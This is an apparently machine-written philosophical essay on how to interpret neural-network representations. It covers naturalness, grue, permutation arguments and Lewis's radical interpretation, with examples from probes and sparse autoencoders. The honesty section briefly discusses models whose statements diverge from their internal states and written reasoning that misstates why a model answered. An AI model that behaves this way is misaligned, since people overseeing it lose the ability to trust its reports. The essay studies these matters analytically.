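# Whether a model's representations should be interpreted by human concepts or by the model's own

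## Why interpretation needs a standard of naturalness

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI system is doing in terms people can understand. The system is usually a neural network, a program whose internal states are long lists of numbers, called activations, that change with each input. Researchers assign meanings to patterns in these numbers. They conclude, for example, that one pattern stands for Paris and another for a black piece on a certain square of a game board. Sometimes two assignments of meaning fit every observation equally well, so researchers need some other basis for choosing between them.

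Philosophers first met this problem in interpreting human speakers. One influential answer appeals to naturalness, the degree to which a category is a real or simple grouping rather than a contrived one. On this view, "green" is natural and "green until next March, blue afterwards" is not. But judging simplicity requires a standard, and an AI model may not divide the world as people do. We therefore have to decide whether to base that standard on human categories or the model's.

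### What it is for a state to represent something

A representation is an internal state or pattern that stands for something and that the system uses in its computation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) groups the many theories of what determines what a representation stands for around two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents cats when it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. According to the use principle, a state represents cats when it drives later processing and behaviour related to cats. Most philosophers now doubt that either principle is enough alone. The information principle works well for perception but poorly for concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle works better for those concepts, but it often doesn't determine which of several things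 a state represents.

The field's everyday tools follow the same two principles. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, for instance to tell the patterns caused by cat pictures from those caused by other pictures. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about cats. The network may not use that information, though, because a large network contains many correlations. To test whether it does, researchers also alter the activations. In a network that had learned to play the board game Othello, they changed the pattern that a probe classified as a black tile on one square to match the pattern for a white tile. The network's moves changed accordingly, which is evidence that it used the information. Probes can find only categories that their builders thought to look for, because somebody has to label the training examples.

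A sparse autoencoder is trained without such labels. It is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The largest one that Anthropic's researchers built for their model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that feature, the model began to talk obsessively about the bridge.

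However, labels are still needed at the end, when somebody has to say what each unit means. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. The Golden Gate unit can also fire at other bridges, so it may stand for the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes misfire, or it may stand, without error, for a looser class of bridges that English has no word for. Chalmers raises a similar doubt about a unit that researchers named "sycophancy". It is active when the model flatters the user, but one can flatter without having a concept of flattery.

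### Karl

Philosophers call the general task radical interpretation, a name Donald Davidson gave it in 1973. Davidson's interpreter starts with no knowledge of the speaker's language and has only behaviour to go on, including signs of which sentences the speaker holds true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the interpreter cannot tell what an utterance means without some idea of what the speaker believes, and cannot identify the beliefs without understanding the utterances. Davidson proposed starting with a principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards, takes a sound that recurs in the presence of rabbits to be about rabbits, and revises from there.

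*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974), a reply to Davidson, widened the evidence for interpretation. It takes as given every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles, including his whole history and the causal dependences among his parts. The task is to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words from these facts. Lewis was asking how the physical facts settle the mental ones, to the extent that anything does, rather than how someone could discover them in practice.

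Lewis also wanted two lists of Karl's beliefs and desires, one as Karl could express them in his own language and the other as we could express them in ours. He held that, even if Karl turns out to speak our language, whether he could use a certain string of sounds to state a belief is independent of whether he believes, as we would put it, that snow is white.

A solution has to respect what Lewis took to be the common-sense theory of persons, which he summarized in six principles. It should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have in his place, and these should give him good reasons for what he does. His speech should fit a convention of uttering a sentence only when it is true. The rules that assign meanings to his sentences should be finite and preferably simple. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason to be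 deceptive or secretive. Whether he holds a belief should not depend on whether it is stated in his language or in ours.

Nobody has the full physical facts about a human being, but researchers have a neural network's weights and activations and can check what the network would do under other conditions. Chalmers takes this as a reason to revive Lewis's project for machines, with computational facts in place of physical ones. He also points out that Lewis's format requires a sentence, in our language or Karl's, for every belief on the list, but an AI model might have contents that no sentence in either language expresses. The interpreter may then need new notation to state them even imperfectly.

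Lewis closed by taking it on faith that two rival interpretations could not both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. He admitted that some indeterminacy was likely, for instance where no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several compromises come about equally close. But if anyone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect rivals, he wrote, they would have proved that some constraint was still missing.

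### A scrambled interpretation that fits

Rival interpretations are easy to build, at least for the reference of words. The best-known method is the permutation argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* illustrates it with three sprinters, Usain Bolt, Justin Gatlin and Asafa Powell, and three true sentences: "Bolt is Jamaican", "Powell is Jamaican" and "Gatlin is not Jamaican". Here is the ordinary interpretation next to a scrambled one.

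| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Scrambled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "is Jamaican" | applies to Bolt and Powell | applies to Gatlin and Bolt |

All three sentences keep their truth values under the scramble, even though every name now refers to the wrong person. "Bolt is Jamaican" is now about Gatlin, and it is true because "is Jamaican" now applies to him. "Powell is Jamaican" is about Bolt, to whom "is Jamaican" also applies, so it is true. "Gatlin is not Jamaican" is about Powell, to whom "is Jamaican" does not apply, so it is true as well. The objects need not even be people. If "Bolt" stands for the number 3, "Gatlin" for 4 and "Powell" for 5, and "is Jamaican" applies to the odd numbers, the same three sentences are still true.

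The general recipe uses any one-to-one shuffle φ of the objects. A name that referred to *a* now refers to φ(*a*), and a predicate that applied to the members of a set now applies to their images under φ. Since φ(*a*) is in the new set exactly when *a* was in the old one, each simple sentence keeps its truth value, and a routine induction extends this to all sentences built from simple ones. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams, 2007) gives an example in which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and the predicates are adjusted to compensate, so that the two changes cancel out. Considering merely possible situations does not rule out such reinterpretations, because one can shuffle each predicate's application in every possible situation and so preserve the conditions under which each sentence would be true.

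Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without losing anything, because only the overall pattern matters. Williams understandably finds this unacceptable as a claim about reference, because it would leave no fact of the matter about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney.

The argument works only when the truth of whole sentences is the only evidence, and Williams thinks that a causal theory of reference escapes it. Bolt, not Gatlin, is at the start of the causal chain that leads to people's use of "Bolt". Probes and interventions supply links of this kind between a pattern in a network and things outside it, so interpretations that agree with the ordinary one on every case so far are more worrying rivals than a wholesale shuffle of the model's contents.

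### Naturalness as a tie-breaker

Lewis came to think that the missing constraint was naturalness. On his later view, the right interpretation best balances eligibility, which is how natural the contents it assigns are, with fit to the evidence. A category counts as more natural if it has a shorter definition in a basic vocabulary. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, gives a toy measure that counts the connectives (words like "and", "or" and "not") in the shortest definition of the category assigned to each word, then adds up the counts for all the words in the language. The lower the total, the more eligible the interpretation.

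Scrambled interpretations tend to do worse on this measure. The only general way to describe the scrambled extension of "is Jamaican" is to describe the Jamaicans and then apply the shuffle. If the ordinary category takes *n* symbols to define, the scrambled one takes at least *n* + 1 when defined this way. This is a good reply to anyone who builds deviant interpretations out of the ordinary one. But Williams points out that the scrambled set might have a quite different, shorter description, so the argument is not a proof.

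Putnam objected that any added constraint is just more theory, which itself needs interpreting. A suitably scrambled interpretation, which also reinterprets the word "natural", will make the sentence "our words stand for natural properties" come out true along with the rest. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint, which is different from making a sentence about the constraint true. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, is otherwise sceptical of Lewis's theory but finds this answer wholly persuasive, because the constraint belongs to the theorist's account of how speakers relate to the world, and the speakers themselves need not believe it. This is perhaps easier to see with a network, which can have contents without having any beliefs about what naturalness is.

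### Grue

The tie-breaker relies on a basic vocabulary that we have not yet discussed. An example from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why the choice of vocabulary matters. Let *t* be some future time. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. Bleen is defined the same way with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are green, those first examined after *t* will be green, whereas if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue.

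"Grue" looks like a cheat, and counting connectives seems to show why. Written out in full, its definition is:

> (examined before *t* **and** green) **or** (**not** examined before *t* **and** blue)

That makes four connectives, where "green" needs none. But suppose that someone grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words. To that person one would have to explain "green" as follows:

> (examined before *t* **and** grue) **or** (**not** examined before *t* **and** bleen)

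Four again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* observes, the two languages mirror each other completely. It is no use protesting that "grue" smuggles in a date, since "green" smuggles in the same date for anyone who starts from the other side. "Blue" and "bleen" also take four connectives each in the vocabulary that lacks them, so Williams's totals for the English words "green" and "blue" come out like this:

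| What "green" and "blue" stand for | Total if green and blue are basic | Total if grue and bleen are basic |
|---|---|---|
| green and blue | 0 | 8 |
| grue and bleen | 8 | 0 |

The evidence is the same in every cell, and so is the counting rule. Only the starting vocabulary differs, and it reverses the verdict.

This problem also arises for neural networks. Suppose a probe picks out a pattern that has responded to green things, and only green things, in every image so far. The pattern has then also responded to grue things, and only grue things. Intervening on it may well make the model write "green", but whether the model's word "green" stands for green or grue is also in question. Because the weights are fixed, the pattern would no doubt keep responding to green things after *t*. But representations can misfire, so a defender of grue can count the later responses as errors, just as a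 researcher might when the Golden Gate unit fires at some other bridge. To rule out the grue interpretation, we have to say by what measure it is worse.

### Which vocabulary?

Each choice of basic vocabulary produces a different ranking of interpretations and therefore, as Williams notes, a different account of what words refer to. Four such vocabularies have serious support.

- The world might supply it. Lewis took as basic the properties that a finished physics would list, so that green would be more natural than grue even if nobody had ever existed.
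- Human concepts might supply it, meaning the categories that people already have or can readily grasp and use.
- The model might supply its own, in the form of the distinctions that it encodes and computes with, whether or not people have words for them.
- Or the standard might come from use: from what makes the system's behaviour rational, or from purposes that the system and the people around it share.

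Goodman's own solution was that "green" is preferable to "grue" because people have used it in far more of their past generalisations and predictions, which he called entrenchment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, some philosophers suspect that talk of objective naturalness merely projects human concerns onto the world.

The choice among these standards would seldom matter in practice if a model's categories were the same as ours. How much it matters depends on how the categories differ, which they can do in at least four ways.

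Recoding is the mildest difference between a model's concepts and ours. The model draws the same distinctions as people do but in other terms, just as any temperature in Fahrenheit has an exact equivalent in Celsius. The grue language is also a recoding of ordinary English, provided that both include "examined before *t*", since each language can then define all the other's words. Recoding therefore preserves everything that can be stated, but it can change which statements count as simple.

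In refinement, the model's categories are finer than ours, much as a paint shop sells a dozen shades that its customers would all call "white". Using the coarser word is usually harmless, but sometimes the truth of a sentence depends on a difference the word doesn't mark. Williams recounts the philosopher Hartry Field's argument that physicists before the twentieth century used "mass" in a way that equally fitted rest mass and a sum that includes kinetic energy. The sentence "A body gains mass as it speeds up" is false of rest mass but true of the sum.

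Two categories cross-cut when they overlap but neither contains the other. Williams imagines that French speakers apply "vert" much as English speakers apply "green", but with the boundary shifted a little towards blue. Some bluish shades would then be vert but not green, and some yellowish shades would be green but not vert. Translating "vert" as "green" would work for grass but fail for certain teacups in those shades.

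A missing counterpart is a category for which people have no similar concept. Someone who has never watched football can see where every player is standing and still have no notion of offside. Williams gives a more exotic example, the Ectoplasmians, who are aliens living in surroundings whose most important features we have no words for. The line between missing counterparts and the other cases is blurry, because a long enough definition can sometimes provide a substitute. For example, English had no word for grue before Goodman, but one sentence was enough to introduce it.

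### Truthfulness and honesty

People want interpretations of AI models mostly so they can know whether to rely on what a model says. That depends on both whether the model is truthful, meaning its statements match the world, and whether it is honest, meaning they match what it internally takes to be true.

An experiment that Chalmers describes illustrates the difference between honesty and truth. Researchers located the part of a language model, GPT-J, that seemed most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained that part to favour "Rome". The altered model then said that the tower was in Rome, and even advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. If the edit really changed what the model represents as true, these answers were honest but untrue. It may not have done so, because the change was inconsistent. When given "Rome has a tower called", the model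 did not answer with the Eiffel Tower. If the edit had worked perfectly and the model had still answered "Paris" because users expect to hear it, that answer would have been true but dishonest.

We can judge whether a model is truthful by interpreting its words and checking them against the world, but to judge whether it is honest, we must interpret both its words and its internal states and compare them in a common vocabulary. Lewis assumed that beliefs normally show in speech, except in speakers who have a reason to deceive. But we cannot identify those speakers without already knowing something of what they believe and want. Asking a model to reason aloud does not solve this problem because, as Chalmers notes, the reasoning it writes often misstates why it gave its answer.

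The comparison gets harder when the categories differ. Suppose a model's internal colour category has the same boundary as the imaginary "vert", and the model is shown a teacup that falls just inside that category but just outside the English "green". The model outputs "The cup is green", which is false in English. If the internal state means green, the model has made an honest mistake. If it means vert, the model classified the cup correctly and used the nearest English word, and whether that counts as honest depends on how closely a word has to match the category.

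## Naturalness fixed by the world

The teacup puzzle is about which category the model's internal state stands for. Some categories may be better than others, no matter who uses them, and a correct interpretation would have to favour the better ones. This would settle the puzzle without relying on English speakers' concepts or the model's. Philosophers usually credit this view to David Lewis, though they dispute whether he held it.

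### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous, such as donkeys, things Fred owns, things that are golden or wooden, and grue things. Any two objects then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike. Properties in this sense cannot explain why two electrons resemble each other, because an electron and a spoon share just as many.

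Lewis therefore picked out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties matter to what things can cause. There are meant to be just enough perfectly natural properties to describe the world completely. Lewis left open whether naturalness comes from universals, which are entities wholly present in each thing that has them, or is a basic fact with no further explanation. Either way, it doesn't depend on anyone's language or interests.

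Lewis thought physics was our best guide to the perfectly natural properties, and mass and charge are typical candidates. In a 1984 paper that Williams quotes, Lewis said that it takes long chains of definition to get from the perfectly natural properties to cats, pencils and puddles, and far longer chains to reach the classes that are hopeless candidates for what a word means.

### Trading fit against eligibility

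On this account, an interpreter first collects data about whole sentences. For instance, French speakers say "la neige est blanche" only when they believe that snow is white, so the interpreter pairs that sentence with the situations in which snow is white. The interpretation that best balances fit with these data against eligibility determines what each word refers to, and there is nothing more to reference than that.

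*Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams, 2010) makes the count of connectives more exact. The interpreter writes each word's content in a canonical language, which has predicates for the perfectly natural properties and logical devices such as "and", "not" and "every". If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, the property of having both takes one connective to express, so it scores 1. As before, the interpreter chooses the interpretation with the lowest total score.

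Without a canonical language, any theory could be stated simply. For any long theory T, we can invent a predicate F that applies to things just in case T is true. "Something is F" then conveys everything in T in three words. Lewis had met this problem in his work on laws of nature, which he took to be the generalisations in the simplest and most informative theory of the world. He avoided it by measuring a theory's simplicity only after restating the theory in natural terms. Williams points out that eligibility is the same measure applied to a theory of what words mean, which makes it look much less like something Lewis invented just to rule out scrambled interpretations.

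The trade-off can be illustrated with whales, which people used to call "fish". Many philosophers would say that those people were wrong about whales, rather than right about some wider class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 40 connectives to define the class that contains herring and carp but no whales, and 30 to define whales. Defining "fish or whale" then takes 71, counting the "or". Suppose also that the data include three sentences that call whales fish.

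| What "fish" stands for | Definition length | Sentences it makes false | Total at 5 points per false sentence | Total at 20 points per false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class without whales | 40 | 3 | 55 | 100 |
| The class with whales | 71 | 0 | 71 | 71 |

At 5 points, the old speakers were talking about fish and making mistakes, while at 20 points they were talking about a different class and were right all along. Lewis did not say how much fit to give up for eligibility, so his theory is clearest when the candidates fit equally well and differ only in eligibility.

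### Newton's "mass"

Newton's use of "mass" seems to have fitted rest mass and relativistic mass (which includes kinetic energy) equally well, and Field concluded that the word did not determinately refer to either. But physicists now generally use "mass" for rest mass, which is the same in every frame of reference, and we want to say that Newton had a theory of mass. As Williams explains, we can say so if something makes Newton's word refer to rest mass rather than relativistic mass, and the greater naturalness of rest mass would do that.

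Similarly, people used to believe that whether two events are simultaneous does not depend on the observer. It seems better to say that they were talking about simultaneity and were wrong than to find some contorted relation that makes their belief true and say they were talking about that. An interpreter who cares only about making people's sentences true will struggle to find them in error, whereas naturalness allows a word to refer to something its users misunderstand.

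These cases are good evidence that something other than use can settle reference, but they don't show that definition length in the language of physics does so. Williams notes that a causal theory could also imply that "mass" refers to rest mass, if rest mass enters into causal relations and the sum does not. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) suggests another explanation of the whale story, that competent speakers may already understand "fish" to mean something like "member of the most natural class that contains these animals". Naturalness would then be part of what they mean by "fish", but need not be part of what they mean by "bachelor".

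Schwarz also thinks that an external constraint would let meanings change without speakers knowing. He imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If eligibility counted for enough, "poiu" could mean only the members of the administration without anybody realizing.

### When words refer to numbers

In 2007 Williams argued that eligibility can also go wrong on a much larger scale. The argument relies on Leon Henkin's 1949 proof that every consistent theory is true under some interpretation. For example, a theory might consist of two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". Both are true if the only objects are the numbers 0 and 1 and "dog" applies only to 0.

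If the claims a community regards as too obvious to question leave open whether there are only finitely many things, we can choose a suitable number *n* and interpret those claims so that they are all true of the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. Since *n* is finite, we can list the numbers each predicate applies to. Writing out all the lists takes some enormous but finite number of connectives, *m*.

The complexity of the ordinary interpretation, which competes with this one, depends on physics. Defining "human" in perfectly natural terms means defining people in terms of the most basic particles. If quarks were made of still smaller particles, every definition would get longer. Let *L*(*k*) be the complexity of the ordinary interpretation in a world with *k* extra layers below the quarks. *L*(*k*) grows without limit as *k* increases, while the complexity of the numerical interpretation, *m*,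 stays the same because the platitudes don't mention anything so small. So for some *k*, *L*(*k*) is greater than *m*, and the numerical interpretation is favored over the ordinary one even though people in that world live and talk just as we do.

The numerical interpretation, unlike a scrambled one, is not built from the ordinary one, so it avoids the added complexity of a shuffle. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean and sees no reason to be confident that ours isn't one, because nobody knows whether *L* or *m* is larger in our case. Whether "table" refers to tables would then depend on how many layers there are beneath the quarks, which is hard to believe.

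The argument is directed at the version of the theory in which the data are only the truth values of platitudes, and Williams leaves open whether it would work against a version with richer data. It also assumes that perfectly natural properties exist only at the bottom level.

### From physics to shoes

Even without Pythagorean worlds, it is unclear how to define a shoe in the vocabulary of particle physics, and Williams admits to having no idea what such a definition would look like. The measure also gives odd results for science. The equations of population ecology are short, but "predator" and "prey" would have very long definitions in physical terms, so general relativity would count as the simpler theory. Williams suggests that this may be harmless, because nobody has to choose between the two. Rival theories in ecology would both need the long definitions, so the added length would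 roughly cancel out when comparing them.

Williams examines two ways to bring naturalness closer to ordinary life. One is macronaturalism, which adds perfectly natural properties at higher levels, wherever there are laws, causes and objective similarities, so that geology and biology supply some of their own. Extra layers beneath the quarks would no longer lengthen the definition of "human". But shoes are not a biological kind, and "promise" and "cruel" would still need definitions. Admitting more higher-level properties makes such words easier to define, but the theory then explains less. If psychology can contribute belief, the science of meaning could presumably contribute reference, which the theory was supposed to explain. Macronaturalism is also hard to reconcile with the idea that perfectly natural properties can vary independently, since two physically identical animals could hardly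 differ in their biology. Williams is reluctant to revise an account of the world's fundamental structure just to repair a theory of language.

Comparative naturalism takes comparisons as basic, such as that green is more natural than grue or that biological kinds are more natural than kinds of artefact, and does not rely on definitions. But an interpretation assigns contents to many words at once, so the comparisons still have to be combined. Williams imagines a language with three predicates and three candidate interpretations, A, B and C, whose assignments rank as follows.

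| | "rock" | "tree" | "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most natural | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Least natural | C | A | B |

A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner. Lewis could add up the scores because definition lengths are numbers, but bare comparisons can't be added. One could take it as a further basic fact that naturalness comes in numerical degrees, but each such addition makes the starting point more elaborate and harder to accept.

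### Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate

Williams asks why, even if all these definitions exist, eligibility should depend on this canonical language and not another. Sensible Sandy measures eligibility as Lewis did, while Crazy Cate uses a shuffled language. Where Sandy has a predicate for charged things, Cate has one for things whose counterparts under some fixed shuffle φ are charged. Cate's measure favours a shuffled interpretation of English, on which "London" might refer to Sydney. Yet Sandy and Cate agree on the truth conditions of every whole sentence.

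Field had raised a similar challenge to causal theories of reference, and he thought the choice was ultimately conventional. If a theory of meaning only has to get the truth conditions of sentences right, either scheme will do, just as driving on the left and driving on the right both prevent collisions. But some conventions are worse than others. A country could have everyone switch sides at midday, but a driver whose watch had stopped would then be on the wrong side. Williams suggests that Cate's scheme is needlessly complicated in the same way. Under the scheme, speakers' theories also become needlessly complicated. Someone who says that a ball fell because it was pushed would really be explaining what happened to the ball's shuffled counterpart.

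But what counts as "complicated" again depends on the language. By Cate's measure, Sandy's scheme needs the extra symbols, just as "green" does for someone who grew up with "grue". To choose between the measures, Williams appeals to the philosopher Ted Sider, who holds that we should aim to believe truths in concepts that match the structure of the world. On this view, Sandy's measure is better because it uses the concepts that ideal thinkers would use.

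That is a strong claim about how one ought to think. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a weaker claim, that some truths are more worth knowing than others. For example, it is better to find out whether neutrinos have mass than to memorise a telephone directory. But they do not see how anything of intrinsic value could depend on the system of representation in which one holds a belief. If they are right, the world may still have a structure, but that alone does not make the structure the standard for interpreting a model's representations.

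### What Lewis held

Schwarz argues that Lewis never held the theory that others attribute to him and test. The passages that seem to state it come from discussions of Putnam, where Lewis adopted Putnam's assumptions for the sake of argument and said it would be better to start with thought than with language. Lewis did sometimes develop positions that he rejected. In his own theory, conventions among speakers settle the truth conditions of any sentence short enough for people to use. Naturalness helps only with sentences too long for anyone to use and with some remaining indeterminacy in what people believe, and Schwarz doubts that it is much needed even there.

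Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness matters to meaning, but only through rationality. A speaker who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably believe that all emeralds are green, but would need more evidence to believe that they are all grue. A charitable interpreter therefore attributes the first belief to the speaker, whose words get their meaning from beliefs like it. On this view, "use plus naturalness" is a rule of thumb that fails in extreme cases.

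Pythagorean worlds are one such case. Weatherson imagines that O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and that Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. If the sentence were about numbers, it would have given Daniels no reason to get up. The numerical interpretation fits the platitudes but makes people's responses to what they hear senseless. This reply is convincing because it uses more evidence, and it depends very little on naturalness.

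Weatherson also separates two kinds of naturalness. Metaphysically natural properties appear in laws and make the things that share them resemble each other, while epistemically natural properties are suitable for generalising from a sample. Colours are good for generalising, but physics has little use for them. Being an electron is as natural as anything in physics, yet Weatherson thinks people could not safely generalise about electrons without first learning that they are a natural kind. Interpretation needs epistemic naturalness, and Weatherson allows that this might depend partly on how humans in fact generalise, in which case the world alone would not set the standard.

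### One ranking with many jobs

Dorr and Hawthorne raise the same worry more broadly. They list eleven claims that Lewis made about naturalness, including that the perfectly natural properties fix all the other facts, vary independently of one another, appear in simple statements of the laws, make things similar and are easy to refer to. They suggest asking how many of these roles any single ranking of properties could fill. They give several reasons for doubt but don't take a side.

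Lewis held that things which share all their perfectly natural properties, part for part, are duplicates. Two particles that differ only slightly in mass are not duplicates, so they must differ in some perfectly natural property. The obvious candidates are exact masses, such as 4.183748 grams. But exact masses are not independent, since nothing can have two of them, and a minute difference in mass hardly makes two things dissimilar. A law stated in terms of exact masses would be an endless list of cases, and it is very difficult to refer to one exact mass and not its neighbours. So what makes rest mass a good meaning for Newton's word "mass" is apparently different from what makes an exact mass fundamental.

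### A network's internal states

None of these philosophers was writing about neural networks, so applying their view to networks is an extrapolation. Williams does mention that an interpreter could start from sentences in a language of thought, an inner code in which a mind stores its beliefs, instead of from speech. For a network, the interpreter could start from activation patterns. The interpreter would record what causes each pattern and how it affects the output, find the contents that fit, and choose the ones with the shortest definitions in natural terms. The choice would not depend on whether English has a word for a content or on how easily the network can compute it.

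The pattern that responds to green things would stand for green, not grue. A pattern in a network trained on chemistry might stand for a real kind of molecule that no chemist had noticed, and its occasional responses to other molecules would be errors. How often networks learn such categories is an empirical question, and the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they often do.

The teacup case has a fairly clear answer too. Neither the English boundary of "green" nor the slightly bluer boundary of "vert" is special in physics. The two concepts are therefore about equally eligible, and vert is the better interpretation because it fits better. The model classified the cup correctly, and the falsehood came from the English word. The dispute between Sandy and Cate matters less here. Shuffling the contents of a model's words and internal states in the same way preserves any match between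 them, so it doesn't affect whether the model is honest.

The view is much less helpful for most of the concepts language models handle. Nobody can compute how long a definition of flattery, sarcasm or a contract clause would be in the terms of physics. Telling a researcher to pick the shorter definition therefore would not help them decide whether a "sycophancy" unit represents flattery or only lavish praise.

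Numerical interpretations are also a more realistic worry for a language model than for people, because its inputs are numbers that encode pieces of text, and all its states could be read as being about those numbers. Weatherson's reply works reasonably well for a model that acts, such as one that opens the file a user asked for, since its behaviour makes sense if its states are about files. The reply has less support if the model only continues text.

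Dorr and Hawthorne sketch a version of Lewis's theory that might suit networks better. It requires a natural relation between a creature's internal states and their contents, but the contents themselves can be odd. An interpreter may attribute strange beliefs to someone whose internal structure is strange in a corresponding way. An interpreter of a network would therefore need to examine its internal organisation before deciding which contents are too contrived.

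## The case for human concepts

Flattery has no short definition in the terms of physics, but English has a word for it. If researchers measured simplicity in human vocabulary, they could see at once that "flattery" is a simpler interpretation of a unit than "flattery, except on Tuesdays". This makes human concepts a convenient standard, but to show that they are the right one, their defenders have to explain why categories that suit people should determine what a neural network's states represent.

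### Counting in English

Williams calls the simplest version of this idea parochial eligibility. The interpreter still trades fit against eligibility, as Lewis proposed, but writes the definitions in English instead of the vocabulary of fundamental physics. Shoes and string, which were hard to define in physical terms, now score 0 because English already has words for them. English is also reasonable in practice, since people write semantics textbooks in natural languages plus some technical terms.

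The theory is less trivial than it looks, because its pairing of "duck" with ducks depends on how English speakers use the word rather than on a dictionary. If they had always used "duck" for rabbits and "rabbit" for ducks, an interpretation that swapped the two would fit their usage much better and would be no less eligible. The English vocabulary determines which categories are most eligible, and usage determines which of them each word refers to.

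Scoring concepts by their definitions in English works badly for categories that cross-cut ours. Suppose a model's internal colour category has the boundary of "vert", which is slightly bluer than "green". With invented numbers, say that defining vert in English takes 12 connectives, and that the model has classified three teacups in a way that fits vert but not green. If each connective adds 1 point and each misfit adds 3, green totals 9 and vert totals 12. Because the lower total wins, the model would count as having the concept green and getting three cups wrong, whereas the physics standard favoured vert. Williams calls this a kind of imperialism, since English distinctions override the ones that usage suggests.

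Williams lists further problems. English includes words such as "refers" and "true", so using it to explain reference would be circular. The word "that" can pick out anything, so even a scrambled category could be expressed in one word. And the theory would no longer help us work out what Newton meant by "mass", because its only answer would be that "mass" refers to mass, whatever that is.

Williams thinks a modified vocabulary could avoid most of this. An interpreter might use the terms of completed physics, chemistry and biology, listing them as basic without claiming that they belong to the world's fundamental structure. These terms are fairly neutral between English and French, and none of them means "refers". But "shoe" and "promise" would again need long definitions in these terms.

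Alternatively, the interpreter could edit English by removing words like "refers" and "believes", removing words based on confusions, and adding a word for every distinction similar to an arbitrary one in English. "Vert" then becomes as easy to express as "green", so the three teacups determine which of the two is meant. Replacing the older, confused "mass" with "rest mass" gives Newton's word an important quantity to refer to.

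Edited English suits language models better than a scientific vocabulary does because it keeps the words for flattery and sarcasm. But once every boundary near an English one is equally acceptable, usage mostly determines which one to choose, and human concepts only rule out categories far from ours. Ruling out distant categories is useful against grue but a drawback when the model has a category with no human counterpart, since an editor has no English word to start from.

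Williams suggests that the words of the Ectoplasmians, aliens whose surroundings we cannot describe, do not refer in our sense. Their words stand in a similar relation to things, but one would define that relation using some other basic vocabulary. A researcher who said the same of a model's unfamiliar categories would concede that the human standard is wrong for them.

### Sporks and valence

Even edited English is one vocabulary among many. Whether sporks are especially easy to refer to depends on whether the interpreter starts from the English of 1900 or of 2000. Williams does not find this troubling, because philosophers were worried that they could not find even one account that reduces reference to something else, so several slightly different ones would be welcome.

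Rejecting a shuffled English as the interpreter's starting point, in which every word applies to the shuffled counterparts of the usual things, is harder to justify. Sider's view that ideal thinkers use the world's own concepts gave a reason to reject shuffled physics, but nothing comparable favours English. Williams is willing to accept that the choice is a convention. There would still be a fact about what our words refer to, given the relation we have chosen to call reference. Williams also hopes that a shuffled language would be worse, because it is better to think about shoes directly than about their counterparts.

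Whether a convention is good enough depends on what we use contents for. Field compared reference to valence, roughly the number of bonds an atom can form. A theory that merely listed each element's valence would be laughable, because valence explains how elements combine. Williams concludes that a list of English categories is an unacceptable basis for reference if reference explains things, but so far unobjectionable if it doesn't.

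Interpretability researchers want to explain what models do. For example, they say that Claude talked about the Golden Gate Bridge because they had amplified a feature that stood for it. If what the feature stands for depends partly on which words English had in 2000, then part of this explanation has nothing to do with Claude.

### Could there be concepts we cannot translate?

If we had no alternative to human concepts, choosing them would not be just a convention. Davidson (1973) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we cannot make sense of concepts radically different from ours. He linked having a set of concepts to having a language, so two speakers have different concepts only if we cannot translate between their languages. He then asked what could show that a creature had a language if we couldn't translate any of it.

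To say that the creature's language organises the world differently, we have to identify the things it organises, and then we already share many concepts with its speakers. Similarly, someone can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, such as shirts and shoes.

One might instead say that the creature's statements fit the evidence. Davidson replied that to fit all possible evidence is just to be true, so the language would have to be largely true but untranslatable. However, our grasp of truth depends on translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to imply a statement like this for every sentence:

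> "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the French. Without a translation, we would not know what it means for the sentence to be true.

An intermediary would not help either. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that she can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We would still be relying on our own translation of Saturnian to conclude that she was translating anything. Researchers who ask one AI model to explain another's categories are in a similar position, because they rely on their own interpretation of the first model's explanation.

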